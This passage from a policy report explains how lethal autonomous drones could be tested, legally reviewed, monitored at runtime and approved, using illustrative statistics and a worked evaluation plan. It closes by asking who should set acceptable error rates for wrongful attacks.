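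Chile and several other countries also regretted the removal of a paragraph that would have barred states from making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The December version would have let states keep such weapons only in small numbers, for training and for developing countermeasures. The paragraph would have given a failed legal review a clear consequence. India said that the paragraph on legal reviews and the measures to reduce risk had received less attention than other parts of the text and needed more discussion.

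Political declarations add promises without legal force. The United States launched one on the military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. Under the declaration, states should ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning, for example through monitoring. This is weaker than requiring a new review, because a drone's safety features can keep working while its network learns to attack the wrong vehicles.

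The November 2026 review conference left the status of all these provisions open. Most governments wanted binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the mandate narrowed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

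ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention's consensus rule lets any single country block an agreement. A government that dislikes a testing requirement can therefore insist on removing it. Until governments adopt a binding instrument, a state that fields a lethal drone has the same international duties to review and test it as before the conference.

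## Extra guidelines for lethal autonomous systems

In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a list of 22 practices for testing military AI. The list came out of nearly two years of "track 2" dialogue, in which academics and former officials talk without committing their governments (CNAS, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*, 2024). It is not binding, but it shows what specialists from rival powers could agree on.

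Most of *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) could apply to any military AI, but three of the practices are specific to lethal weapons. Testers should choose their methods according to how well people can interpret the model, check that the weapon can fall back to a safe mode, and take special care if it keeps learning in use. The guidance gives no numbers. Errors by generative AI in weapon control must stay within "negligible limits", which someone else has to specify. The last practice advises caution until states have more experience of developing, testing and fielding these systems, but some of that experience can only come from fielding them.

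The experts agreed on aims more than on methods. The methods come mainly from the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook and from individual researchers.

### Choosing and building the model

Operators cannot check a drone's choice of target once the data link has failed, so a team has reason to prefer a model that engineers can inspect beforehand. Software instrumentation can help, for example by recording which part of the image raised the model's score, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that it may not make an AI component understandable. A model that is easy to inspect may also recognise fewer vehicles. If it misses five more tanks in every hundred, officials have to decide whether finding faults earlier justifies the extra misses.

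The model must also be able to abstain. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which considers human certification of weapons as an alternative to human control of each attack, rules out autonomous engagements under high uncertainty for now. One way to apply this is to require a high score before an attack and to report test results at several score thresholds. The figures here are invented.

| Lowest score at which the drone may attack | Armoured vehicles selected | Other vehicles selected |
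|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 480 of 500 | 200 of 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 430 of 500 | 20 of 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 375 of 500 | 2 of 10,000 |

At the strictest threshold, the drone misses a quarter of the armoured vehicles. But over the supply road described earlier, its precision would rise from 33% to about 97%.

The enemy can exploit this caution, since a crew may get the drone to hold fire by making its tank look odd enough. A high threshold also gives little protection when the scores are wrong, as in the Air Force's missile-detection test. Testers therefore need pictures of vehicles and places that aren't in the training data, and should count how often the model withholds a decision on them.

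Under the 2024 model practices, teams should assure the custody, provenance and quality of their training and test data. Weapons teams especially need to do this because they mix scarce real pictures with synthetic ones, and an enemy may tamper with either. For each picture, a team can record the source, date, sensor, labeller and any later changes. It can also store a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to detect alterations. If analysts later discover that a batch of captured footage showed decoys, the team can find every model trained on it. Keeping these records slows down a team that has to retrain overnight, and a complete record does not prove that a label is correct.

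The US testing manual already requires a test set that developers never see, but the set loses value with each detailed report of failures. One solution is to report only a pass or a fail and to limit the number of attempts. Suppose an agency wants to rule out a rate of 1 wrongly flagged vehicle in 5,000. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a single attempt needs about 15,000 encounters without an error. If the agency allows five attempts and stops at the first pass, it can keep the total chance of a lucky pass to 5% by allowing only 1% on each:

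encounters needed = ln 0.01 ÷ ln(1 − 1/5,000) ≈ 23,000

Developers will object that they cannot fix a fault nobody has described. The agency can show them the scenes that caused the failure, but it then needs new scenes for the next test. A government with only a few pictures of an enemy's latest vehicle must also choose whether to use them for training or testing.

### Testing for a contested battlefield

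In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They studied agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps and can use other software as tools. They left out older kinds of machine learning, such as the drone's vision network, but their conclusion is useful for that network too. They found that existing practices do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims, such as those about a bounded set of missions, are possible if the methods mature.

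Officials should fix those bounds before the trials, because a team that chooses the operating envelope afterwards can exclude the conditions in which the weapon failed. Suppose a drone fails on 1% of flights in each of 12 conditions, and testers fly it 100 times in each. Four or five conditions will typically show no failures by chance. If the team then limits the envelope to four of these, it can present 400 flights without a failure, which would appear to show a failure rate below 0.75%, although the true rate is 1%. But an enemy can move the fighting outside a fixed envelope, so the weapon may be unavailable when soldiers most need it.

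Each condition within the envelope needs its own error rate, reported with the number of trials and an upper limit. Two wrongly flagged vehicles in 10,000 is a rate of 1 in 5,000, but the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 1,600. The Department of Defense suggests plotting failures over time to show whether a system is improving, and warns that most of the statistical models for this ignore changes in the environment. Failures may fall merely because the trials moved from winter to summer. Reporting each condition separately avoids mistaking such a change for an improvement in the system, but it leaves fewer trials per condition and so a looser upper limit for each.

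Testers also need to count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets. The guidebook lists major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions as possible measures, and the 2024 model practices call for plans to identify catastrophic errors in advance. Neither document explains how to weigh an attack on a bus against a missed tank. Suppose model A makes 3 wrongful attacks and misses 40 tanks, while model B makes 1 wrongful attack and misses 260. If one wrongful attack counts as much as 100 misses, A scores better, with a total of 340 to B's 360. If it counts as much as 200 misses, B scores better, with 460 to A's 640.

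Choosing the weight in a combined score is therefore a moral judgement, but the score alone does not show it. Officials can make the judgement visible by setting a limit on wrongful engagements, then choosing the model that misses the fewest targets among the models that meet that limit. They should also set a minimum recall to protect their own soldiers.

The Department of Defense and the 2024 experts both recommend testing with an active opposing team, because an enemy will search for whatever makes the drone fail. The department wants this team to attack in repeated rounds, using varied methods. For weapons that recognise people, *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) suggests testing more specifically whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, whether it can assess the surroundings,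 and whether disguises and decoys defeat it.

Like other searches for faults, the opposing team's attacks do not give an error rate. A more useful measure is the effort each successful attack took, such as three people working for four days. If deceiving the drone takes little effort, officials have good grounds to refuse approval. If the team fails to deceive it, officials learn less, because a real enemy may try something the team did not think of.

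Simulations need a similar check against reality. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends that each test plan specify how far testers will rely on simulation and how they will validate it, particularly if they expect an enemy to deceive the model. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly simulated trials and gradually adding real people and equipment. To compare simulated and live results fairly, testers can record the simulator's prediction before each live trial and count how often the result differs. They can also fly the software on stand-in aircraft first, from a foam hobby plane up to the X-62A fighter. The main weakness of stand-ins is that they may move differently from the final drone and carry a different camera.

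Trials also need the people who will use the weapon, because the experts' test includes whether operators can supervise it under operational conditions. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) gives a medical example of why the setting matters. AI tools for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Planting errors in long, routine exercises would reduce this effect but not remove it.

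### Keeping a fielded weapon within its limits

No set of trials covers every situation, so the Department of Defense recommends adding runtime assurance. On the drone, the monitor could work as follows:

1. Before the mission, engineers write limits that a simple program can check, such as the permitted area, the duration and the lowest acceptable picture quality.
2. During the flight, the monitor reads the position, clock and sensors many times a second, preferably through connections that the complex software cannot alter.
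3. The monitor compares the readings with the limits, allowing time to react. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and takes three seconds to turn back will cover 60 metres, so the monitor must act at least that far inside the boundary.
4. If a reading breaks a limit, the monitor blocks any attack and switches to a simple backup, such as returning or landing.
5. The monitor records the event so that engineers can look for the cause.

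Testers can check the monitor by feeding it false positions, frozen images and sensor faults, then counting how often it acts too late or without cause. The department warns that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define and to check in real time. The monitor itself also needs verification.

Runtime assurance prevents only the errors that break a limit. In a hypothetical example, a drone without a monitor makes 100 wrongful attacks, 30 of them outside its permitted area or in smoke too thick for its camera. A monitor that stopped 29 of those 30 would still leave 71 wrongful attacks, 70 of them within the limits.

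Officials then need to judge all this evidence together, which is the purpose of an assurance case. Tate would require arguments for three claims: the system will dependably do what its users intend, it will dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. Each decision needs its own case, because a range safety officer deciding whether to let the drone fly unarmed over an empty range needs different evidence from an official deciding whether to let soldiers take it to war.

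The Department of Defense advises breaking the main claim into smaller ones and listing "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine the argument. One part of the drone's case might look like this:

- Claim: the recogniser rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for armoured ones on open roads in summer.
- Evidence: it made no such mistake in 15,000 recorded encounters.
- Argument: the recordings resemble the traffic on the planned missions.
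- Defeater: they contain no cars piled high with the belongings of fleeing families.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part of assurance cases for agentic systems, because behaviour in tests no longer corresponds to behaviour in use in the way established methods assume. The same danger exists for the drone, since a reviewer who sees 15,000 encounters without an error may not ask whether any of them included families. Assurance cases also take a lot of work, and the department admits that it is hard to assess how much confidence they justify overall.

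Approving the weapon one task at a time narrows what each approval has to cover. The department compares this to training people, who qualify for one job at a time, and it would not certify the weapon for tasks with too little evidence. However, judging whether a machine has performed a complex task well enough can be subjective.

Conn and colleagues instead divide the weapon by autonomous capability, such as navigation or facial recognition. They propose a public international database of capabilities and their known risks, and a more detailed, probably confidential database for each weapon. One government could then learn from faults that another had found in a similar component. But officials would still have to test the complete weapon on each task.

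Many serious failures are too rare to show up before a weapon is fielded. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that testing continue while weapons are in use, including attacks on them by opposing teams. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) argues that armies should use surveillance and other intelligence to find out how their weapons affect civilians, instead of waiting for reports of harm.

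Commanders should not conclude from a single wrongful attack that a drone exceeds its error limit. If the limit is one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions, a drone exactly at the limit has a 33% chance of carrying out at least one in its first 400 missions. The army should still pause to find the cause, because every copy of the drone probably has the same fault.

Monitoring matters because a weapon's use can reveal faults that were there from the start. In a hypothetical case from Kwik, drones kill several civilians because the model makes errors on a local clothing pattern seen from a certain angle. A rule that requires a new review only after a change to the system or its surroundings would not apply, since neither has changed. Kwik would still reopen the review, and might bar the drones from regions where people wear such clothes. Reopening reviews would burden states with few resources.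 Kwik also expects a formal review to take more than a month, so commanders would have to act on early reports in the meantime.

The sources suggest several triggers for new tests or reviews:

| Trigger | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial change in algorithms, missions, places, targets or expected countermeasures | Directive 3000.09 | New senior review |
| Move to a different operating environment | *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* | New tests and a search for new hazards |
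| Discovery of a fault that was always there | Kwik | Revised legal review and new limits on use |
| Evidence reaches a stated expiry condition | Richard and colleagues | Action by whoever is responsible for the remaining uncertainty |
| Change to non-critical software, isolated from critical software | Department of Defense | Limited tests only |

If too many kinds of change trigger retesting, a weapon could stay in testing permanently. The exemption for non-critical software reduces the amount of retesting, but someone has to classify each change correctly. For example, a new image compression method may look like a minor change, but it alters every input to the network.

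### An evaluation plan for the drone

A short plan for the hypothetical drone shows how these additions work together and where the evidence runs out. All its numbers are illustrative.

Officials first define the operating envelope as open roads and fields in one region, in daylight, from May to September, with vehicles 100 to 400 metres away. They divide it into three conditions: clear air, dust and light smoke. Commanders may not use the drone on missions where scouts expect it to encounter more than five civilian or friendly vehicles.

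The error limit is one wrongful attack per 1,000 missions in each condition. To show that the drone meets this limit, testers would need about 3,000 unarmed missions per condition without it selecting a wrong target, or 9,000 across the three conditions. The drone passes five civilian or friendly vehicles on each mission, but the mission counts as one trial because the five encounters are not independent. At 20 missions a day, the trials would take 450 days. Only about 150 days a year fall within the envelope, so the testing would take three summers.

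The testers can run 900 missions, or 300 per condition. They also test the recogniser alone on 15,000 independent recorded encounters with civilian and friendly vehicles per condition, taken from the government-held set. An opposing team gets ten days to deceive the drone.

Under the withholding rule, the drone must hold fire if the model's score is below 0.99, if it has lost sight of the vehicle since classifying it, or if the monitor detects a broken limit. Testers count every withheld attack. The drone must still select at least 70% of armoured vehicles.

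Approval lapses if the network, camera or processor changes, if the system moves to a new region or is given a new type of target, if a new enemy disguise is discovered, or after one confirmed wrongful attack. Testers must then repeat the trials that the change affects. Approval also expires at the end of September, and a named officer is responsible for withdrawing it.

Suppose the drone passes everything. It selects no wrong target, and it selects 160 of the 200 armoured vehicles in the trials.

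| Claim | Evidence | Do the tests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 missions, in each condition | 300 clean missions per condition | No, they support only about 1 in 100 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 on average | 900 clean missions | No, they support about 1 in 300, for an equal mix of the conditions |
| The recogniser wrongly flags at most 1 vehicle in 5,000 | 15,000 clean recorded encounters per condition | Yes, if the recordings match the missions |
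| The drone selects at least 70% of armoured vehicles | 160 of 200 | Yes, for the types and conditions in the trials |
| An enemy cannot deceive the drone | Ten days without a success by the opposing team | No |
| The drone will be as reliable next summer | None | No |

The recogniser's good result does not establish the main claim. With five vehicles per mission, a recogniser error rate of 1 in 5,000 would alone reach the limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions, and the tracker and the strike rule could add more errors.

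Officials could approve a narrower use. If the testers flew all 900 missions in clear air and again saw no wrong target, they could claim a rate of at most about 1 in 300 for missions that meet civilian or friendly vehicles. Commanders might then use the drone only in clear air and only where no more than one mission in four meets any such vehicle:

limit per mission = 1/300 × 1/4 = 1/1,200

This meets the requirement only if the scouts forecast the traffic correctly. To check this, the testers would have to compare the scouts' earlier forecasts with what aircraft later filmed on the same roads.

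### Who decides how many errors are acceptable

None of these sources gives an agreed figure to replace the plan's invented limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions. The Department of Defense advises documenting the tolerance for risk before deployment but does not set it. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing from the decision to field a system, which an authority outside the test organisation typically makes. Tate leaves the regulating authorities to judge how much reliability is enough, given the benefits and risks that they, and perhaps the public, perceive.

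It is unclear which public's views should count when the system is a weapon. Voters at home may care most about their own soldiers, who benefit from early fielding. The civilians most likely to die in wrongful attacks usually live in another country and have no say in whether the weapon is approved.

Officials could avoid choosing a number by requiring the weapon to do at least as well as people. Human crews also make such mistakes. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses the 1994 case in which American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq during Operation Provide Comfort, and describes similar incidents as still too common. But a list of incidents does not give a human error rate to compare the weapon against. The Department of Defense recommends human performance standards but warns that relevant ones may not exist. Its tools for this method were still in development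 in September 2025.

Someone also has to choose which people to compare the weapon with. Rested crews with time for a second look would set a stricter standard than exhausted crews under fire. The best crews, whom an army might send on the most delicate missions, would set a stricter standard than average ones. The comparison takes many trials. For example, crews might wrongly attack 6 of 3,000 vehicles and the drone 3 of 3,000. If both were equally prone to error, chance alone would put the drone at least that far ahead about one time in four.

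Even if drones performed as well as human crews on each mission, they could kill more civilians in total, because an army can launch far more drones than it has crews. At a rate of one wrongful attack per 1,000 missions, 100,000 missions would produce 100 wrongful attacks on average. It is unclear from the sources whether the limit should be on the error rate per mission or on the total harm over a whole war.
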